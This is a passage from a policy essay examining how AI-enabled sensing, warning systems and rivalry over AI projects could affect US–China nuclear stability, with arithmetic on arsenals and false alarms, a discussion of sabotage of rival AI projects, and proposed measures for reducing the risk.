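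Someone who expects China to achieve global dominance could answer that it need not make such a drastic demand. It could take Taiwan, then press Japan to close American bases, then set the terms of trade for the rest of Asia. The United States would not consider any single step worth a nuclear war, but together the steps could leave it isolated. Control of Taiwan's chip factories might also extend China's lead in AI, and the extra computing power could help it find American submarines.

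This argument makes a slow loss of American influence plausible. But other countries could see each step and anticipate the next, and the United States would have time to strengthen its forces. Isolating the United States would still not let China dictate American laws or occupy American cities. To do either, China would have to turn its partial advantage into a disarming one, and it would again face all the difficulties of finding every submarine. Goldstein and Salib think that if China overcame those difficulties, it could demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the world.

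### Gaining dominance without nuclear weapons

AI might also let China dominate without confronting American nuclear forces. For example, it could make China's economy many times larger, or help China influence foreign voters and break into computer networks. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that new kinds of power like these might get around nuclear weapons, but doubted that they would let one nuclear-armed state force another to give up something vital.

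His main example is North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, yet they have rarely been able to make it do things it strongly opposes. Years of sanctions have not persuaded it to give up its nuclear weapons. Those weapons are only part of the reason. North Korea resisted American pressure long before its first nuclear test in 2006, and it also has artillery within range of Seoul and support from China. The United States also failed to get its way in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where it had superior wealth and technology and its opponents had no nuclear weapons.

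North Korea's government has survived, but it has almost no influence over how the world economy works or which technologies other countries use. If the United States fell far behind in AI, it would still be much richer and better connected than North Korea, but it could lose markets, allies and the ability to set international rules. It could not credibly threaten nuclear war in response to Chinese companies making better products.

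Nuclear retaliation would be more relevant to a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid and killed many people. A president could treat that as an act of war, and China would have to consider the risk. The threat of retaliation would be less effective if nobody could tell who was responsible, or if China caused the damage gradually. A long campaign to influence elections, steal research and make American companies depend on Chinese AI might never include a single act that justified nuclear retaliation. The United States would have to counter it with better computer security, its own AI industry and alliances that other countries wanted to keep.

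## How the buildup and fear of AI sensing raise the risk of nuclear war

A government that fears for its nuclear forces acts on beliefs about its rival that may be false. If Chinese leaders concluded that American AI could track all their mobile launchers, they would have reason to build more missiles and prepare to fire them sooner, even if the software lost track of most of the launchers within an hour.

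The United States would find it hard to reassure China, which cannot inspect American software the way it can count American silos from space. Nor can Washington prove that it has no secret program. Chinese planners also have reason to assume the worst, because underrating American tracking could lose them their whole force, while overrating it would waste money on missiles. American planners face the same choice when they judge whether Chinese sensors threaten US submarines.

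### Larger arsenals

If a first strike destroys a fraction d of a state's N missiles, and defences stop a fraction s of the rest, N(1 − d)(1 − s) missiles get through. The table shows how many missiles China would need for 50 to get through.

| Share China expects to lose in a first strike | Share of survivors it expects defences to stop | Missiles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 250 |
| 90% | none | 500 |
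| 90% | half | 1,000 |
| 95% | half | 2,000 |

If China expected to lose 95 per cent of its missiles in an attack instead of 90 per cent, it would double its force so that the same number would survive, even if the new estimate was wrong. American planners would then see 2,000 missiles and could not be sure that China had built them only to have 50 left after an attack.

Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, found a similar process in Chinese strategic writings. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. This one is "entangled" because it involves both nuclear and conventional weapons. As China's conventional forces in the region grew stronger and the United States developed low-yield nuclear weapons, Chinese strategists became more afraid that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons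 in a war. They also came to see American conventional weapons as a threat to China's nuclear forces. China has responded with a larger nuclear force and with conventional means of attacking US missile defences, including anti-satellite weapons, cyberattack and jamming.

Zhao (2020) predicted in *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* that China would modernise its forces faster if China and the United States did not address Chinese worries about American missile defences. China's stockpile has since grown from the low 200s to about 620 warheads. This growth fits the prediction, but it would also fit the political motives Zhao has stressed more recently.

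American fears add to the problem. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, suggested that hundreds of new silos amounted to a first-strike capability whatever China intended. *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* (Fravel et al., 2023) warns that inferring motives from weapons alone leads to worst-case assumptions. China makes such assumptions more likely by never saying how many weapons it needs. It promises only a "minimum" deterrent, and the Arms Control Association's *The Security Paradox in China-U.S. Relations* notes that Beijing can redefine this minimum at any time.

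The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) argues that an arms race is not inevitable, because China has no history of seeking parity, and that a race would be better than a failure of deterrence. The second point has some merit, since extra warheads do not start wars by themselves. The risk of war depends more on how a state plans to keep its warheads from being destroyed.

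### Launch on warning and false alarms

China cannot hide its silos, so an attack would destroy most of the missiles in them unless China launched them before the attack landed. Its leaders might have a couple of minutes to decide, and they could not recall the missiles if the warning turned out to be false.

In September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko gave a false warning of incoming American missiles, triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that he had not expected a real attack to start with so few missiles. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls this the best-known public case of a machine error nearly causing a nuclear war. How close it came is uncertain, because Petrov could not launch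 anything himself and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation.

The same alarm would be harder to dismiss during a war. Suppose a system detects every real attack and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. If *a* is the chance of a real attack in a given hour and *f* is the chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is roughly *a* ÷ (*a* + *f*).

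| Situation | Illustrative chance of a real attack in a given hour | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| Conventional war going badly | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

The equipment is equally reliable in all three rows. An officer who doubted the alarm in peacetime would probably be right, but in a war the same doubt would look reckless, even when the alarm was false.

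If a second kind of sensor had errors that were equally rare and independent of the first's, both would raise a false alarm in the same hour about once in a million years. This protection against false alarms disappears if both sensors rely on the same faulty software, or if the enemy has already destroyed one of them.

Adding AI to a warning system brings its own problems. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones, and that an enemy might deceive it. Officers might also trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. In one set of experiments, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. In 2003, American forces fired on their own side because they put too much trust in the Patriot missile system's identification of aircraft.

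But AI could also recognise a launch sooner. If Chinese leaders have only two minutes to deliberate, two more would double their time. Armed forces have only just begun to put AI into nuclear systems, so there is little evidence yet about which effect will be larger.

### Dispersal and delegated authority

A state can protect its missiles by scattering them instead of preparing to fire them quickly. AI could help American analysts notice sooner that China was arming its launchers and sending them out. But the analysts would still have to decide whether China was protecting its missiles or preparing to use them, because both start in much the same way.

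The United States might respond by dispersing its bombers and sending more submarines to sea. Chinese leaders would learn from satellite images that the aircraft had left, and would have to make the same judgement. Both sides could become more alarmed even if neither had planned an attack.

The United States would be most tempted to strike in the few hours or days before China's launchers dispersed. China could shorten that period by dispersing them early, but this would alarm the United States in crises that might otherwise have passed quietly.

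If Chinese leaders feared that an attack would kill them or cut their communications, they could also authorise field commanders to fire. Horowitz suggests that AI may push states to delegate this authority by making conventional war so fast that leaders fear they will have no time to decide. More people could then fire by mistake. If 30 commanders each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 3 per cent.

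China's leaders would be reluctant to delegate control of nuclear weapons to a force they have just purged. The same distrust might tempt them to centralise control through software, which would reduce the risk from disloyal commanders but would not prevent false alarms.

### Attacks on satellites, radars and networks

In a war over Taiwan, each side would want to stop the other from finding and hitting its ships and aircraft. Some of the satellites, radars and communications that support conventional forces also support nuclear ones. Acton (2018), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that a state could mistake an attack on these shared systems for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. Russia's early-warning radars, for example, can track satellites as well as missiles. The United States might destroy them to protect its satellites, but Russia might think the aim was to disable its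 early warning before a nuclear strike.

Missile defence makes the confusion worse. American defences rely on early-warning satellites, so China might attack those satellites to get a limited number of conventional missiles through. Doing so would also remove some of the evidence an American president would use to judge whether a nuclear attack was coming.

According to a Carnegie Endowment (2018) study, Russia could begin preparing to launch its intercontinental missiles if it lost its warning satellites. Under normal procedures, it would wait to launch them until ground radars confirmed an attack or an enemy destroyed the radars. An enemy that attacked both the satellites and the radars for conventional military reasons could therefore remove the last check on a nuclear launch.

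Cyber operations are especially hard to interpret because an intruder who only wants to read messages may need much the same access as one who plans to block a launch order. Acton reports that China seems particularly worried about such intrusions. If it found American software in its command network, it could become convinced that a disarming strike was close.

Crews can quickly switch China's DF-26 missile between conventional and nuclear warheads, and Leveringhaus (2025) reports that analysts fear this could lead to unintended escalation. If the United States bombed a DF-26 unit to protect its ships, it might unknowingly destroy nuclear warheads. In 2017 the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge concluded that American conventional attacks on Chinese command systems could provoke a nuclear response even if the United States did not intend to threaten China's deterrent.

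There is little wartime evidence to test this. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, although India denied hitting a nuclear site. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. But that war lasted only a few days, and neither government's survival was at stake the way the Chinese Communist Party's might be in a long war over Taiwan.

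### Hunting submarines in a conventional war

American attack submarines would try to sink the Chinese submarines threatening US ships. Many of these targets would be near the protected waters where China keeps its missile submarines. An American crew might sink a missile submarine by mistake, or destroy the attack submarines and ships guarding it. Beijing might not know which had happened, because a submarine that misses a radio report may be sunk, damaged or just staying quiet.

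Chinese leaders would have some reason to suspect a deliberate campaign. Stefanick notes that the US Navy's 1986 Maritime Strategy openly included plans to attack Soviet missile submarines. The Navy has not emphasised such plans against China, but in 2018 the commander of US forces in the Pacific said that an armed Chinese missile submarine gave China a capability that "must be countered".

Better AI could help crews tell a missile submarine from an attack submarine and avoid sinking the wrong one. It would also make Beijing more afraid that the United States could find all of China's missile submarines.

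The growth of China's land-based nuclear force should make the loss of submarines less alarming. If China lost three of its six missile submarines, it would lose 36 of about 620 warheads, or 6 per cent. The losses might still matter a great deal if Chinese leaders saw them as the first stage of an attack on the whole nuclear force.

### Pressure to strike first

Suppose a leader expects to lose F cities by striking first and W cities by waiting until the enemy strikes. If the chance that the enemy will strike is q, and waiting otherwise leads to peace, then striking first appears to cost less only if

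F < qW, which means q > F ÷ W

If F is 50 and W is 60, the leader would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that an attack was coming. If an AI system led an American president to believe, rightly or wrongly, that striking first would reduce the losses to six cities, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

China, by contrast, has no prospect of disarming the United States, so striking first would save few Chinese cities and F would stay close to W. Frightened Chinese leaders would have less reason to launch everything they had than to fire on warning, or to use one or two nuclear weapons in the hope of shocking Washington into stopping. Even a small attack could lead to a larger one.

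Each side's fear would also increase the other's. An American president might think China was likely to fire because it expected an American attack, and Chinese leaders might guess that the president was thinking this. Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The formula leaves out other choices, such as conceding, negotiating or waiting another hour. No nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, even during the Cuban missile crisis. That record is encouraging, but none of those governments believed it could find nearly all of a rival's hidden weapons.

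### Sabotaging a rival's AI projects

A government that expected to lose its deterrent to AI might attack the AI before it was ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers will sabotage any rival project that could give one state overwhelming power, including the ability to find submarines and mobile launchers. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think it already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. Their escalation ladder runs as follows:

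- spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a model or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building its data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and a rival could sabotage the work during that time. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain their escalation ladders in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report violations without revealing secrets.

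As long as the United States leads in AI, China has more reason to consider sabotage. A missile attack on an American data centre would be an attack on American soil, and a president would be unlikely to treat it as a commercial dispute. Even covert sabotage could cause trouble, because training a large model often goes wrong for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these failures as useful cover for a saboteur, but a government might also mistake its own engineers' error for sabotage by a rival.

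*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the standoff is stable only if states can see and disrupt each other's projects. Both are probably possible today, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. Lonergan doubts that states could deter the development of superintelligent military AI. States do not know what it would look like or which signs would show that a rival was close to building it, so they could not tell the rival clearly where to stop.

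Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before the feared event, based on an intelligence forecast. Governments have sometimes held back in such cases. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### Reasons to expect less danger

A larger Chinese force could make several of these paths less likely. If China had 1,000 warheads that could reach the United States and expected 10 per cent to survive a first strike, it would expect to have 100 left, compared with five if it had only 50 such warheads. With the larger force, its leaders could wait rather than launch after a doubtful alarm or the loss of a submarine.

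In an article for a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, Horowitz similarly argues that states will probably take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they are confident they can retaliate. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for giving AI a central role in nuclear forces, while Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone. This contrast fits his argument but is weak evidence for it, because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

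Uncertainty about AI may also make leaders cautious. Horowitz points out that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation. In 2016 the head of the US Air Force's nuclear command said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. Leaders would have even more reason to be cautious about a first strike, because nobody can rehearse one.

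The Soviet warning system that gave a false alarm in 1983 could have led to a hasty launch, even though the Soviet Union had many warheads on submarines and far more in total than China has now. If China relies on silos and launch on warning, it could have a much larger arsenal and still be dangerously exposed to false alarms. It would benefit most from missiles that could survive an attack without being fired quickly.

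Caution may also take time to develop. Horowitz thinks people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. He considers the first period the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Armed forces could overtrust a rapidly improving AI system for longer, because their experience with one version would be a poor guide to the next.

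### What restrains the risk in December 2026

New START expired in February, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). China was never part of the treaty, but the United States may now add warheads that could threaten Chinese silos. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal between Washington and Moscow to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. That period ended in August without a new treaty.

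The United States has since taken steps that China could find threatening. In March it flew a Minuteman missile with two test warheads, and it has continued work on Golden Dome. In August, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported that new guidance for US nuclear forces will accept the idea of limited nuclear war. Chinese strategists already feared such a war. Xi and Putin had criticised American nuclear policy in May, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026).

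In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful because neither government has to give up anything it openly wants. But it is not a treaty, and it does not cover the AI that might detect an attack, sort intelligence or suggest responses. Kimball argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but not enough, because a president could make the final choice from a misleading list of options.

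The leaders of China, Russia and the United States held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point declaration. Only the last point concerns nuclear weapons. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not limit any arsenal or mention AI.

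The peace declaration also sets no timetable for negotiations, Lotz noted in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026). Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin's First Trilateral* (2026), the council's president, Michael Froman, judged that "optics took precedence over substance".

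The promise of talks is still a change. The United States and China last held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, and Beijing then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the summit left out Beijing's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control.

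But China may not have dropped the demand. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he will cut 2,000 American weapons. If those came from the US stockpile of 3,700, the United States would have about 1,700 left, still nearly three times as many as China. Trump called deep cuts "a hard thing" for him.

### Measures that could reduce the risk

The easiest first step is probably for the United States and China to notify each other before testing long-range missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do this in 1988, and China and Russia signed a similar agreement in 2009. The United States and China have no equivalent agreement, although China warned the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in 2024.

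Notification would not have prevented the alarm of 1983, since no missile had been launched. A notice can also fail to reach the right people within a government. In 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar operators, who took the rocket for a possible American missile. In a war, a government might also suspect that a notice of a "test" was a trick. These are good reasons to connect notification to a direct line between warning centres, but not to reject it.

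Limits on tracking submarines would address a more serious danger but would be much harder to agree on. The two countries could promise not to follow each other's missile submarines, or the United States could keep its attack submarines out of certain waters. Neither could easily check that the other was complying, because submarines are designed to hide. The United States would also give up more than China, because it has some ability to track China's missile submarines while China has almost none to track US ones.

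The Navy would object that a protected area would also shelter Chinese attack submarines. The political scientist David Logan, whom Stefanick quotes, accepts that limiting the hunt may mean giving up some conventional advantage to reduce the risk of nuclear use. The United States could avoid the verification problem by restricting its own operations early in a war, but this would reassure China only if China noticed the restraint and believed it was real.

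Talks on AI in nuclear command could begin by defining what human control means. Lonergan reports that the United States and China have struggled to agree on a definition even for AI-enabled weapons in general. Kimball proposes independent audits, regular reports by each nuclear-armed state on its use of AI, and automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Firebreaks seem worth adopting even without a treaty, because no government wants its own software to start a war.

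Audits are less realistic because no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine its command software and find weaknesses to attack. Even a thorough inspection could be out of date after the next software change. Governments could more easily exchange promises to follow general rules, such as requiring evidence from two independent kinds of sensor before leaders consider launching, or not breaking into each other's nuclear command networks. They could not verify these promises either, but each rule would also protect the country that followed it.

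Horowitz suggests another agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on handling dangerous encounters at sea. Armed forces would share information about where they were using autonomous systems and discuss accidents involving them. The agreement would be most useful near Taiwan and in the South China Sea, where a drone might follow a submarine or collide with a ship without anyone having ordered it. China might worry that sharing this information would expose its submarine defences, and American commanders would have similar worries about their own drones.

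Kimball also wants nuclear powers to stop planning for prompt retaliation. The United States could do this more safely than China, because its submarines would survive an attack on its silos. But the United States would give up an option that makes those silos harder to attack, and China could not easily verify the change. China could leave most of its silo missiles without warheads, but it would then have to trust that enough of its mobile launchers would survive. If it believed American AI could find those launchers, it would probably refuse.
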